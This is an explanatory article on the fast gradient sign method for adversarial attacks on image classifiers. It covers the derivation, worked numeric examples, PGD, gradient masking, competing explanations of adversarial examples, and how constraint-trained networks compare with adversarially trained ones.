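# The fast gradient sign method and whether networks trained under constraints resist it

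## What does it mean for a classifier to resist an attack, and which networks are being compared?

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is a way of making a trained classifier give wrong answers. It changes every feature of an input, such as every pixel of a photograph, by the same small amount, in whichever direction raises the classifier's error. Finding those directions takes only one gradient computation. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced the method, which became a standard test of robustness. Researchers have since proposed many ways of training networks to withstand it. Some methods train the network on attacked inputs. Others impose a condition on the network itself, such as a logical formula that its outputs should satisfy or a limit on the size of its weights. It is hard to tell whether such conditions give more protection,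 because published comparisons use different attacks, allow different maximum changes to the input, and define failure differently.

### Scores, losses and two gradients

A classifier takes a row of numbers as input and gives it one label from a fixed list. For example, each handwritten digit in the MNIST dataset is a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, represented as 784 brightness values, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. A neural network passes these numbers through successive layers of arithmetic, whose adjustable parameters are called weights, and produces one score, or logit, per label. The network's answer is the label with the highest score. Many networks also apply the softmax function, which converts the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1 and can be read as probabilities.

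The loss is a single number that grows as the scores get worse for the true label. Classifiers usually use cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gives the true label. If a network gives "7" a probability of 85% for an image of a 7, the loss is about 0.16. At 45% the loss is about 0.80, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

A gradient lists how fast the loss changes as each of a set of numbers changes. During training, the engineer holds the images fixed, computes the gradient with respect to the weights, and moves the weights slightly against it to lower the loss. An attacker who has the trained network holds the weights fixed, computes the gradient with respect to the input pixels, and moves the pixels along it to raise the loss. Backpropagation computes both gradients, so attacking a trained network takes little computation.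 A higher loss doesn't necessarily change the label. In the example above, the loss could rise from 0.16 to 0.19 (a probability of 83%) and the label would still be "7".

### Adversarial examples and their discovery

*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, a review by Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), defines an adversarial example roughly as an input designed to make a model err while still resembling a valid input to a human. The formal definition in *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems*, by Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues (2025), requires that the network's label changes, a human annotator's label does not, and the two images lie close together in the annotator's feature space. Nobody can compute a distance in that space, so experiments limit how much the pixels change and assume that the true label stays the same. The US standards agency NIST (2025)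 classes such attacks as evasion, in which the attacker modifies inputs to a model already in use, rather than poisoning, which interferes with training.

Attacks on learning systems are older than deep learning, and spam filters were an early target. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues started the study of attacks on deep networks with *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They took a correctly classified image, chose a wrong label, and used a numerical optimiser, L-BFGS, to search for the smallest change that would produce that label while keeping every pixel within its valid range. For every network and sample they studied, they found a change that was hard to see. AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labelled every photograph in one altered set "ostrich".

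The comparison with random noise is more informative than the ostrich examples. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 made MNIST digits hardly readable, yet the classifier still got 51% of them right. Crafted changes with a standard deviation of only about 0.06 reduced accuracy to 0%, so the direction of a change evidently matters far more than its size.

Szegedy and colleagues also found that these examples transfer between networks. They split the MNIST training images in half and trained networks on each half. Test images altered to fool a network trained on one half caused an error rate of only 5.9% in a network of the same design trained on the other. When they enlarged the changes from about 0.06 to 0.1, the error rate rose to 43%, whereas Gaussian noise of that size produced 2.7%. The transfer is partial, but it allows an attacker to cause errors in a network without access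 to it.

### What the attacker knows, and how far the attacker may go

A white-box attacker has complete access to the target network, including its architecture and weights. A black-box attacker can only observe outputs, like a customer who submits images to a cloud service and receives labels or confidence values. FGSM needs the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, so in its plain form it is a white-box attack. A black-box attacker can still run it on a substitute network and hope that the resulting images also fool the target. Wiyatno and colleagues consider the black-box setting more realistic, but the white-box setting right for measuring the worst case.

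Every attack also needs a limit, since an attacker who may replace the whole image can always succeed. This limit is the perturbation budget, ε, and it applies to the size of the change as measured by a chosen norm. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes.

Whether a classifier resists changes of a given size can depend on the norm used to measure them and on the attack. Suppose a classifier takes a square image of four pixels, adds the two left pixels, subtracts the two right ones, and outputs "left" if the result is positive. If the left pixels have brightness 0.65 and the right ones 0.35, the result is 0.6 and the output is "left". An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2 can change each pixel by up to 0.2. Darkening both left pixels and brightening both right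 ones by that amount gives 0.45 and 0.55, so the result is −0.2 and the answer flips. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, the same attack gives 0.55 and 0.45, and the answer stays "left". An ℓ2 budget of 0.2 is also too small, because the best attack then moves each pixel by only 0.1 (√(4 × 0.1²) = 0.2). An attacker who changes every pixel by the full 0.2 but chooses each direction at random has a 1 in 16 chance of success, because all four changes must be in the right direction.

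The two norms can differ more in larger images. Changing all 784 pixels of an MNIST digit by 0.1 gives an ℓ∞ size of 0.1 and an ℓ2 size of 2.8. Turning one pixel from black to white gives a size of 1 in both norms. The one-pixel change is therefore smaller in ℓ2 but ten times larger in ℓ∞.

A given ε also doesn't mean the same thing on every dataset. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that a classifier should not respond to changes smaller than the precision of its data, which for an 8-bit image is 1/255 of the brightness range. For photographs they used an ε of 0.007, which matched the smallest bit of the image after the network converted pixels to real numbers. For MNIST they used 0.25, on the grounds that each pixel is essentially ink or no ink and people can still read the altered digits. The MNIST value is about 35 times larger, partly because the networks represent pixels on different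 scales.

Papers also differ on what counts as a failure. *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property* (Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an ambiguous digit that a network classifies as a 7 with 51% probability. A small perturbation that lowers this to 49% changes the label but barely moves the output, so it is a failure only if resisting means keeping the label. Another small perturbation that raises it to 91% keeps the label but moves the output a great deal, so it is a failure only if resisting means that the outputs shift by no more than a set amount. Most of the literature on FGSM measures label changes, but work on logical constraints often measures output shifts, and a network can do well on one measure and badly on the other.

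Clean accuracy is the share of test inputs that a network classifies correctly before any attack. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a named attack at a named ε. Robust accuracy is only an upper limit on accuracy under a better attack, because an attack can miss errors that exist. Casadio and colleagues drew random points from the permitted region around each image and found that the condition that outputs shift by no more than a set amount held 100% of the time. They then ran Marabou, a program that looks for a mathematical proof covering the whole region. For an ordinarily trained network (a smaller one, to keep the proofs manageable) and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, the same condition held for 0.5% of the clothing images they checked. FGSM is far better than random sampling at finding errors, but it still tests only one point per image. Chattopadhyay and colleagues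 also warn that defences are often robust against particular types of attack and that no single mechanism covers them all.

### Baseline, adversarially trained and constraint-trained networks

A baseline network is trained only to fit the labels, typically with cross-entropy loss. A defence has to produce a network that is more accurate under attack than this baseline. The baseline can be very accurate on clean images, but that doesn't indicate how accurate it will be under attack.

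An adversarially trained network learns from perturbed inputs. An attack, either FGSM or a stronger one, generates these inputs throughout training, using the network's current weights each time. The aim is to keep the loss low even at the point within ε of each training image where it is highest, whereas ordinary training minimizes the loss only at the image itself.

A constraint-trained network is trained to satisfy a stated condition as well as fit the labels. The term has no single meaning in the literature and covers at least three families of methods.

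In one family, the engineer writes the desired property as a logical formula, for instance that whenever an input moves by at most ε the outputs move by at most δ, and translates it into a penalty, the constraint loss, which is added to the ordinary loss during training. In DL2, a widely used translation that *Comparing Differentiable Logics for Learning Systems* (2023) summarises, the penalty is zero when the formula holds and positive otherwise. The case for writing robustness as a formula is that, as *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out, the property concerns every point near an image, including points that belong to no dataset, so a network cannot learn it from data alone. The approach is still developing, and in *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification*, Flinkow and Capucci (2026) propose a new logic for it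 and evaluate the result with both attacks and verifiers.

Another family bounds the weights to limit the Lipschitz constant, an upper bound on how much the output can change per unit of change in the input. Szegedy and colleagues had noted that multiplying the bounds of a network's layers gives a bound for the whole network, and suggested penalising large values. *Parseval Networks* (Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues, 2017) turned this idea into a training method that adjusts the weight matrices after each ordinary update so that no hidden layer can amplify a change by much more than a factor of 1.

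The remaining family directly limits some other quantity, which may be the loss on perturbed inputs, the distance the network's internal features move between a clean image and its perturbed copy, or the outputs themselves.

These categories overlap. Like Cisse and colleagues, Casadio and colleagues trained networks on a Lipschitz condition, but they expressed it as a logical formula and penalised violations at sampled points. Cisse and colleagues instead work on the weights, which affects the network's behaviour everywhere. A penalty encourages a property without guaranteeing it. When the verifier checked the networks trained on the Lipschitz formula, it did not confirm that the formula held around any test image. "Constraint-trained" therefore describes the aim of the training, not necessarily its result. Constraint training can also use attacks. Casadio and colleagues chose the points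 at which to apply the penalty using projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that takes many small gradient-sign steps and returns to the permitted region after each. Their constraint-trained and adversarially trained networks therefore both learned from attacked inputs, but the training penalised different things at those inputs.

### Two things called a constraint

Papers on robustness also use "constraint" for the attacker's budget, as when they speak of a perturbation under an ℓ∞ constraint. That is a rule about what the attacker may do to the input, and it applies equally to a baseline network that nobody has constrained at all. An inequality from Cisse and colleagues has a place for each:

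worst-case loss ≤ clean loss + λ × Λ × ε

Both losses are averages over the data. Here ε is the attacker's budget, Λ is the Lipschitz constant of the network, and λ is a fixed number that depends on the loss function (at most √2 for cross-entropy in the ℓ2 norm). A defender can train for a smaller Λ, but ε is part of the threat model, so reporting a better result at a smaller ε makes the test easier without changing the network.

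The inequality holds only if all its terms use the same norm, and in practice they may not. Cisse and colleagues constrained their weights for ℓ2 robustness, whereas FGSM limits the ℓ∞ norm of its perturbation. On an MNIST digit, an FGSM step of 0.1 can have an ℓ2 length of 2.8, so the scores of a network with an ℓ2 Lipschitz constant of 1 could still change by as much as 2.8, which may or may not be enough to change the predicted digit.

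## How does FGSM build an adversarial input in one step?

An attacker who can change each pixel by at most ε wants the change that raises the loss the most. With a neural network, this change is hard to find exactly because the effect of changing one pixel depends on the others. FGSM approximates the loss as linear near the image. Under this approximation, each pixel affects the loss independently, so the attacker can compute the best change from a single gradient.

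### The derivation

Let x be the input, δ the change to it and J(x) the loss, with the weights and the true label fixed. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, so that gᵢ is the rate at which the loss rises as feature i increases. For a small δ,

J(x + δ) ≈ J(x) + g·δ

where g·δ means g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … over all the features. This is the first-order approximation of the loss. The attacker cannot alter J(x), so the task is to make g·δ as large as possible while keeping every δᵢ between −ε and ε.

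Because the ℓ∞ limit applies to each feature separately, the attacker can choose each δᵢ without regard to the rest. The term gᵢδᵢ is largest when δᵢ has the same sign as gᵢ and the full size ε, and it then equals ε|gᵢ|. Making this choice for every feature gives

δ = ε × sign(g)

and a predicted rise in the loss of ε × (|g₁| + |g₂| + …). The sum in brackets is the ℓ1 norm of g. The formula ignores how large each gradient entry is because the ℓ∞ norm counts only the biggest change. Once one pixel has moved by ε, moving all the others by ε is free, even where the gain is tiny.

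In practice the attack has five steps:

1. Pass the image through the network and compute the loss for the true label (the forward pass).
2. Backpropagate from the loss to the input pixels, which gives g (the backward pass).
3. Replace each entry of g with its sign, which is +1, −1 or 0.
4. Multiply the signs by ε and add them to the image.
5. Clip any pixel that has left the valid range, such as 0 to 1, to the nearest valid value.

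The original formula does not clip pixels to the valid range. *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (Papernot, Faghri and colleagues, 2016) describes clipping as an option in the library's widely used implementation. Clipping matters on MNIST because the background is black and a pixel at 0 cannot get darker. The clipped image still solves the linearised problem within the valid range, since each pixel moves as far as it can in the direction that increases the loss, but the predicted increase is smaller than ε times the ℓ1 norm of the gradient.

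### A worked example with four features

Suppose a linear classifier has weights w = (1, −2, 0.5, −1.5) and chooses the true class whenever its score is positive. An input has a score of 1.0, and ε is 0.25. A higher score means a lower loss, so the loss gradient points opposite to w, with signs (−1, +1, −1, +1). FGSM multiplies these signs by ε and changes the features by (−0.25, +0.25, −0.25, +0.25). These changes lower the score by 0.25, 0.5, 0.125 and 0.375, or 1.25 in total. The new score is −0.25, so the predicted label changes.

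Random noise of the same size shifts the score much less. If a coin toss decides the sign of each change, the four contributions partly cancel. The average shift is zero, with a standard deviation of 0.25 × √(1 + 4 + 0.25 + 2.25), or about 0.68. Only one of the 16 possible sign patterns, the one FGSM uses, takes the score below zero.

In this example, the first-order formula underestimates the rise in loss. With the logistic loss, log(1 + e^−score), it predicts a rise of 0.34, but the loss goes from 0.31 to 0.83, a rise of 0.51, because the slope steepens as the score falls. The error doesn't weaken the attack, since the loss depends only on the score and no permitted change could lower the score further. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that FGSM is exact for logistic regression, in the sense that it finds the best permitted change. In a deep network, the gradient can change direction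 between x and x + δ, and then the sign pattern may not be the best one.

### Targeted and ℓ2 versions

FGSM as described pushes an image away from its true label without choosing where it ends up. To obtain a particular wrong label, the attacker computes the loss for that label and steps downhill:

x′ = x − ε × sign(gradient of the loss for the target label)

In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) targeted either a random class or the class to which the network assigned the lowest probability. Targeted and untargeted attacks are identical when there are only two classes, but with more, the quickest way to change a prediction of "7" may produce "9" when the attacker wanted "3".

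Under an ℓ2 budget the features do compete, because a large change to one pixel leaves less length for the others. The best direction is then the gradient itself:

δ = ε × g / ‖g‖₂

where ‖g‖₂ is the Euclidean length of g. The predicted rise in the loss is ε × ‖g‖₂. In the example above, the FGSM step has an ℓ2 length of 0.5. An ℓ2 step of the same length would lower the score by 1.37 instead of 1.25, but it would change the second feature by 0.37, which the ℓ∞ budget of 0.25 forbids.

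Both versions compute the gradient only once, which makes them one-step methods by Kurakin and colleagues' definition. Iterated attacks such as PGD compute a new gradient at every step.

### How the effect grows with the number of features

If a linear classifier has n features and its weights have an average absolute size of m, FGSM changes the score by εmn. Changing each feature by ε with a random sign changes the score by roughly εm√n when the weights are of similar size. With four features, FGSM's change is only about twice as large. With 784 pixels, weights of size 0.01 and an ε of 0.25, FGSM changes the score by 1.96 and random signs typically change it by 0.07, a ratio of 28. This is why Szegedy and colleagues could make a classifier fail with changes far smaller than the noise it tolerated.

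Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that the damage can grow in proportion to n even though no pixel changes more than before. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues corrected this rate in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018). Engineers normally start training with smaller weights when a unit has more inputs, so that its output stays on the same scale. The typical weight then shrinks like 1/√n, and εmn grows only like ε√n. Doubling the width and height of an image quadruples its pixels and therefore doubles the effect.

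They proved this for a broad class of networks with random starting weights, but the proof doesn't show whether it holds after training. To test that, they enlarged CIFAR-10's 32-by-32 photographs to sizes up to 256 by 256 by copying pixels, and trained a network for each size. The ℓ1 norm of the gradient still grew like √n, and so did vulnerability, which they measured with PGD. Training against PGD weakened the dependence on size and eventually removed it, but by then accuracy had begun to fall.

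### The experiments of 2014

Goodfellow and colleagues ran FGSM on several kinds of model. Their main network was a maxout network, in which each hidden unit outputs the largest of several linear functions of its inputs. They compared it with a softmax classifier, which has no hidden layer, and a radial basis function (RBF) network, whose units respond only to inputs close to a stored point. The multi-prediction deep Boltzmann machine in the table is a generative model, meaning it learns what the inputs look like as well as how to label them.

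| Model | Dataset | ε | Error rate under FGSM | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax classifier | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |
| Logistic regression | MNIST, 3s and 7s only | 0.25 | 99% | not reported |
| RBF network | MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |
| Multi-prediction deep Boltzmann machine | MNIST | 0.25 | 97.5% | not reported |
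| Twelve maxout networks, averaged | MNIST | 0.25 | 91.1% | not reported |

Before the attack, logistic regression misclassified 1.6% of 3s and 7s, and the Boltzmann machine misclassified 0.88% of digits. The maxout network was nearly certain of its wrong answers on the adversarial inputs, so rejecting low-confidence outputs would not have caught them. The CIFAR-10 result isn't directly comparable with the others because preprocessing put the pixels on a different scale, with a standard deviation of about 0.5.

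Averaging twelve networks hardly helped. An attack on all twelve caused an error rate of 91.1%, and an attack on just one of them still caused an error rate of 87.9% in the averaged prediction. The RBF network did better. Goodfellow and colleagues call such networks "naturally immune" because their confidence drops sharply when they err. This network's confidence averaged 60.6% on clean images, but its robust accuracy was still below 50%.

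FGSM also works on large photographs, but it fools the network less often. Kurakin and colleagues report error rates of about 63% to 69% on ImageNet for budgets from 2 to 32 on the 0–255 pixel scale. Increasing the budget sixteenfold added few errors, which suggests that the gradient at the original image is a poor guide to larger changes.

### The claim that networks are too linear

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that adversarial examples arise because deep networks behave almost linearly. Engineers build networks from units that are linear over much of their range because such networks are easier to train. The ReLU, for example, leaves positive values alone and replaces negative ones with zero. If the whole network is close to linear around an image, many tiny changes to the image add up as they do in a single weighted sum. The success of FGSM is some evidence for this, since the attack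 would fail if the slope at the image were unrelated to the loss a distance ε away. Szegedy and colleagues had instead guessed that the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks makes adversarial examples possible, and that these examples lie in rare pockets scattered densely through the input space, like the rational numbers among the reals.

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" plots the ten logits for one MNIST digit as it moves steadily along its FGSM direction. The logits follow visibly straight segments, and the wrong answers persist over a wide range of ε, as one would expect if adversarial inputs occupy broad regions rather than tiny pockets.

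Linearity could also explain why adversarial inputs transfer between networks. If every network trained on a task roughly resembles the linear classifier for that task, different networks should make the same mistakes. Goodfellow and colleagues took images that fooled a maxout network and tested a softmax classifier and an RBF network on them. On the images that each model also got wrong, the softmax classifier chose the maxout network's wrong label 84.6% of the time and the RBF network did so 54.3% of the time. The gap supports their explanation, but 54.3% is far more than the 11% that a random choice among nine wrong labels would give. They suggest that the RBF network is partly linear itself, and accept that their hypothesis doesn't explain every shared mistake.

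Deep networks may still be able to resist adversarial inputs, even if their vulnerability comes from behaving too linearly. A network with a hidden layer can in principle be constant around each training image and still give different images different labels, which a purely linear classifier cannot do. Ordinary training doesn't optimize for this property, so the engineer has to build it into the training procedure.

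### Objections to the linear explanation

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, object that the argument from dimension is incomplete because the score is also a sum over n features. If the weights and pixels keep the same distribution as n grows, the score grows in proportion to n too, and the perturbation's effect remains the same fraction of it. They tested this by training linear classifiers on 3s and 7s at 28 by 28 pixels and at 200 by 200. Misclassifying 99% of the digits took an ℓ2 change of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones, or about 0.16 per pixel in both cases when spread over all the pixels.

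This appears to contradict Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, who also enlarged small images and found that vulnerability grew. The classifiers probably explain the difference. Tanay and Griffin's linear classifier learned much the same weight pattern at both sizes, so it could average over the extra pixels. Deep networks seem to keep some of the steepness of their random starting weights, and their vulnerability depended less on image size when Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained them strongly against that steepness. If this explanation is right, high dimension makes a classifier vulnerable only if the classifier fails to adapt to it.

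Neither team's enlarged images contained any new detail. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, started from high-resolution images and shrank them, which is closer to the real situation. Going from 64 by 64 to 400 by 400 pixels reduced the mean squared change needed for 90% success by a factor of about 6 on a set of food photographs and over 20 on a set of AI-generated images. The √n rule predicts a factor of about 39. These figures are for the most robust network at each size, usually an adversarially trained one, and they come from an iterated ℓ2 attack rather than FGSM. They still show that larger images are easier to attack in practice, even if linearity isn't the reason.

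Tanay and Griffin also object that a linear classifier need not have adversarial examples at all. They made images whose left half was random noise and whose right half was entirely black for one class and entirely white for the other. A linear classifier learned to ignore the noise and weigh the right half evenly. To reach its decision boundary, an attacker has to turn the right half grey, at which point a person would also be unsure of the class. The problem is artificial, but it shows that linearity alone doesn't produce adversarial examples, and that the weights must also respond to something people don't notice.

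Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, examined whether networks are linear over the distance that FGSM covers. A ReLU network consists of many linear pieces joined together, and their algorithm finds every piece that a straight line through the input space crosses. The line between an image and its FGSM copy crossed many pieces, though both images would lie on the same piece if the linear explanation held strictly. For ordinarily trained networks on one of their two image datasets, the median FGSM line crossed 1.36 times as many pieces per unit of length as a random line. Neighbouring pieces can have nearly the same slope, so Sotoudeh and Thakur also compared the gradient at the image with the gradients along the line, and found an average difference of over 250%.

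That is strong evidence against the idea that the network is linear between the two images. It is weaker evidence against the attack's logic, because the gradient can change a great deal while the loss still rises along most of the line between them. The perturbation size also matters. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that the size of the gradient closely predicted vulnerability, even to PGD, when each pixel could move by only 0.5% of its range. An ε of 0.25 on MNIST leaves far more room for the gradient to change.

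Sotoudeh and Thakur also found that, for the same change in input, networks trained for robustness crossed up to five times fewer linear pieces than ordinary ones. The robust networks were more linear near the data, which counts against the claim that excessive linearity causes the weakness. Steepness seems a better explanation. A linear function with a small slope resists small changes, and the predicted damage, ε times the ℓ1 norm of the gradient, depends on the steepness of the loss rather than its linearity.

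### Later explanations

Tanay and Griffin propose that adversarial examples arise when the decision boundary lies close to real images. These images occupy only a thin sheet within the space of all possible pixel values. A boundary can separate the classes correctly on the sheet but tilt, in directions along which the training images hardly vary, so that it lies close to the sheet everywhere. The tilt does not reduce accuracy on clean images, but it allows a small step off the sheet to cross the boundary. In their experiments with linear classifiers, stronger regularisation, which discourages large weights, reduced the tilt. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) describes a related hypothesis: once the network classifies a training image correctly, the boundary stops moving away from it and may remain close by.

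Other researchers still treat linearity as one of several causes. *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) suggests that linearity may not explain the loss of accuracy on its own, but that it does more harm when combined with the requirement that a classifier's probabilities add up to 1.

Another line of work attributes adversarial examples to what networks learn. *Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) summarises the view that images contain features that predict the label but can be reversed by a small perturbation. Training only for accuracy encourages a network to use these features. On this view, the network isn't malfunctioning, and two networks make the same mistakes because they have learned the same fragile features.

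Researchers still disagree about what causes adversarial examples. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) attributes them to networks assigning each class a higher-dimensional region of input space than people would. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) propose that the main cause may be superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by letting them overlap, so that small changes to many features can interfere with one another. In toy models, they found that changing the amount of superposition changed robustness and that adversarial training changed superposition. In ResNet18, a standard image classifier, they tested only the effect of adversarial training on superposition, so it is still unknown whether reducing superposition would make a full-sized network more robust.

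## Why is FGSM a standard test, and what can it miss?

FGSM became a standard test because it finds many adversarial examples with little computation. It needs one gradient per image, which takes about as much computation as training on that image once. Its only setting is ε, with no step size, number of steps or starting point to choose, so two teams that use the same ε, pixel scale and clipping can compare their results directly. The pattern of signs doesn't depend on ε, so a researcher can compute the gradient once, scale the signs to twenty values of ε, and plot accuracy against ε with only twenty extra forward passes.

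Goodfellow and colleagues designed FGSM to show that networks behave linearly, not to test defences. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a set of guidelines that Goodfellow co-wrote, states that FGSM "should never be used as the only attack in an evaluation".

### What a success and a failure prove

A successful FGSM attack proves that the network can be fooled, because anyone can confirm that the altered image lies within the budget and that the network mislabels it. A failed attack shows only that the label did not change at one corner of the permitted region, which for an MNIST digit has 2⁷⁸⁴ corners if we ignore clipping. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that an attacker needs only one way past a defence, whereas the defender has to show that no attack works.

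FGSM can miss adversarial examples that exist. In *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints*, Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues (2016) tested LeNet, a small network with 99.08% accuracy on clean MNIST images, at a budget of 20 on the 0–255 pixel scale. FGSM found an adversarial example for 1 of the 10,000 test images. L-BFGS, the slower optimiser that Szegedy and colleagues had used, found one for 1.32% of the images, and the team's own search found one for 7.15%. The true figure may be higher, because their search covers only part of the permitted region.

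FGSM also can't measure the smallest change that causes an error, because every example it produces is at an ℓ∞ distance of ε from the original image. Bastani and colleagues define adversarial severity as the average distance to the nearest adversarial example, among images that have one within the budget. On a larger CIFAR-10 network, their search found adversarial examples for 61.5% of images, at an average distance of 2.82 on the 0–255 scale. FGSM with a budget of 20 would have put all its examples at a distance of 20. Repeating FGSM with smaller budgets gives a better estimate, but it searches only along one line from the image, and the nearest error may lie in another direction.

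An FGSM score is sometimes higher than any network's true robustness could be. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) mentions an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy at an ε of 0.7 for a defence tested only with FGSM. But an attacker who can change each pixel by 0.5 can turn every image the same uniform grey. The network then has to give every image the same label, so it can do no better than guess.

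### A step that goes too far

One way for FGSM to fail is to step over the errors. Suppose an input has a single feature, which the attacker can change by δ, and let the margin m be the score of the true label minus the score of the best wrong label. The network errs when m is negative. Let

m(δ) = 0.2 − 2δ + 2.5δ², with |δ| ≤ 1

At δ = 0 the margin is 0.2 and the slope is −2, so the attacker should increase δ. FGSM uses the whole budget and moves to δ = 1. The linear approximation predicts a margin of −1.8 there, but the true margin is 0.2 − 2 + 2.5 = 0.7. The attack fails, and the larger margin makes the network look safer than before. A step of 0.2 in the same direction gives a margin of 0.2 − 0.4 + 0.1 = −0.1, so the network misclassifies the input. The label is wrong for every δ between about 0.12 and 0.68, but FGSM only tests δ = 1.

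With a budget of 0.5, FGSM would have succeeded, since m(0.5) = −0.175. A larger budget permits every perturbation that a smaller one does, so the network can't really be more robust at ε = 1 than at ε = 0.5.

In real networks, which have many features, FGSM can step in the wrong direction as well as the wrong distance. Sotoudeh and Thakur found that the gradient changes a great deal between an image and its FGSM copy, which suggests that the gradient at the original image is often a poor guide by the end of the step. Mądry and colleagues found adversarial perturbations that pointed, on balance, against the gradient at the original image. FGSM cannot find these because it follows the sign of that gradient.

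### Projected gradient descent

PGD reduces both problems by taking small steps and computing a new gradient after each. It works as follows:

1. Start at the image, or at a random point within ε of it.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point.
3. Move every pixel by a small amount α in the direction of its gradient sign.
4. Bring any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value back to that limit, and clip it to the valid range.
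5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times. If the label hasn't changed, start again from another random point.

In symbols, each step is

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α × sign(gradient at xₜ))

where Π is the return to the permitted region in step 4. In the one-feature example, PGD with α = 0.2 moves from 0 to 0.2 and then to 0.4, where the slope is zero and the margin reaches its minimum of −0.2.

Mądry and colleagues trained one network on MNIST and one on CIFAR-10 to resist PGD, and attacked both in several ways. The last row of the table comes from *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. In that paper, Croce and Hein (2020) ran AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks, on networks from the same work by Mądry and colleagues. Their clean accuracies were up to 0.3 points lower, so they may not have used exactly the same copies.

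| Attack | Accuracy on MNIST, ε = 0.3 | Accuracy on CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD, one run | 93.2% (40 steps) | 50.0% (7 steps) |
| PGD, strongest version | 89.3% (100 steps, 20 starts) | 45.8% (20 steps) |
| AutoAttack | 88.5% | 44.0% |

In tests on adversarially trained networks, the strongest PGD attack on MNIST produced more than twice as many errors as FGSM, using up to 2,000 gradients per image. On CIFAR-10, FGSM overstated accuracy by at least 10 points. On an undefended MNIST network, FGSM alone cut accuracy from 99.2% to 6.4%, so a stronger attack would have added little. FGSM is therefore least informative about networks that appear to resist it, which are the ones that most need testing.

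Mądry and colleagues also tested whether PGD misses much. For a few images, they ran it from 100,000 random starting points. The runs ended at many different points, but the final losses were very similar. They conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would find significantly higher losses, though they accepted that isolated points with higher losses could exist. Their evidence is good for the networks they studied, but it depends on the gradients carrying useful information, which some defences remove.

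### Gradient masking

Gradient masking occurs when a network's gradients keep gradient-based attacks from finding adversarial inputs that exist nearby. Croce and Hein describe a case that needs no training. Suppose a two-class network scores the true label 5 higher than the other label. Multiplying both scores by 100 changes no predicted labels, so every adversarial input is still adversarial. But the gap is now 500, and softmax gives the wrong label a probability of about e⁻⁵⁰⁰, which a computer using 32-bit numbers rounds to zero. The computed gradient of the cross-entropy loss is then exactly zero, and so is its sign. FGSM therefore returns the original image, which the network still classifies correctly.

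Something similar happened with a published CIFAR-10 defence that had 81.3% accuracy on clean images. A version of PGD that used cross-entropy only reduced its accuracy to 79.7%, because almost every entry of the gradient was zero. A similar attack using a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the scores reduced it to 41.2%.

Training can also mask gradients. *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (2020) describes networks trained on FGSM examples whose loss began to curve so sharply near the data that FGSM's linear approximation stopped working. FGSM at first raised the loss about as much as PGD did, but by the end of training PGD raised it far more. The extreme case is catastrophic overfitting, in which accuracy under FGSM stays high while accuracy under PGD collapses.

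Other defences break gradients by design, producing what Athalye and colleagues call obfuscated gradients. A defence may include a step with no usable derivative, such as rounding the pixels. If that step leaves the image nearly unchanged, the attacker can run it as normal in the forward pass and treat it as doing nothing in the backward pass. A defence may instead transform each image at random, which makes a single gradient unreliable, but the attacker can average the gradients over many random draws. A defence may also feed the image through so many successive computations that the gradient vanishes or explodes. The attacker can then look for a different way to parameterise the input that avoids the long chain of computations.

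Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from the ICLR 2018 machine-learning conference whose developers claimed white-box robustness without a formal proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Tailored attacks reduced six of these to between 0% and 9% accuracy and the seventh to 55%. Many such defences had appeared to withstand iterative attacks, so replacing FGSM with PGD is not enough to expose gradient masking.

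### Random-start FGSM and transfer attacks

Random-start FGSM is a way around one kind of masking that still needs only one gradient. Tramèr and colleagues introduced it in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017). The attacker first moves every pixel by a small amount α in a random direction, then computes the gradient at the new point and takes an FGSM step of size ε − α, so the total change stays within the budget. The random step moves the attack away from the immediate neighbourhood of the image, where the gradient may be misleading.

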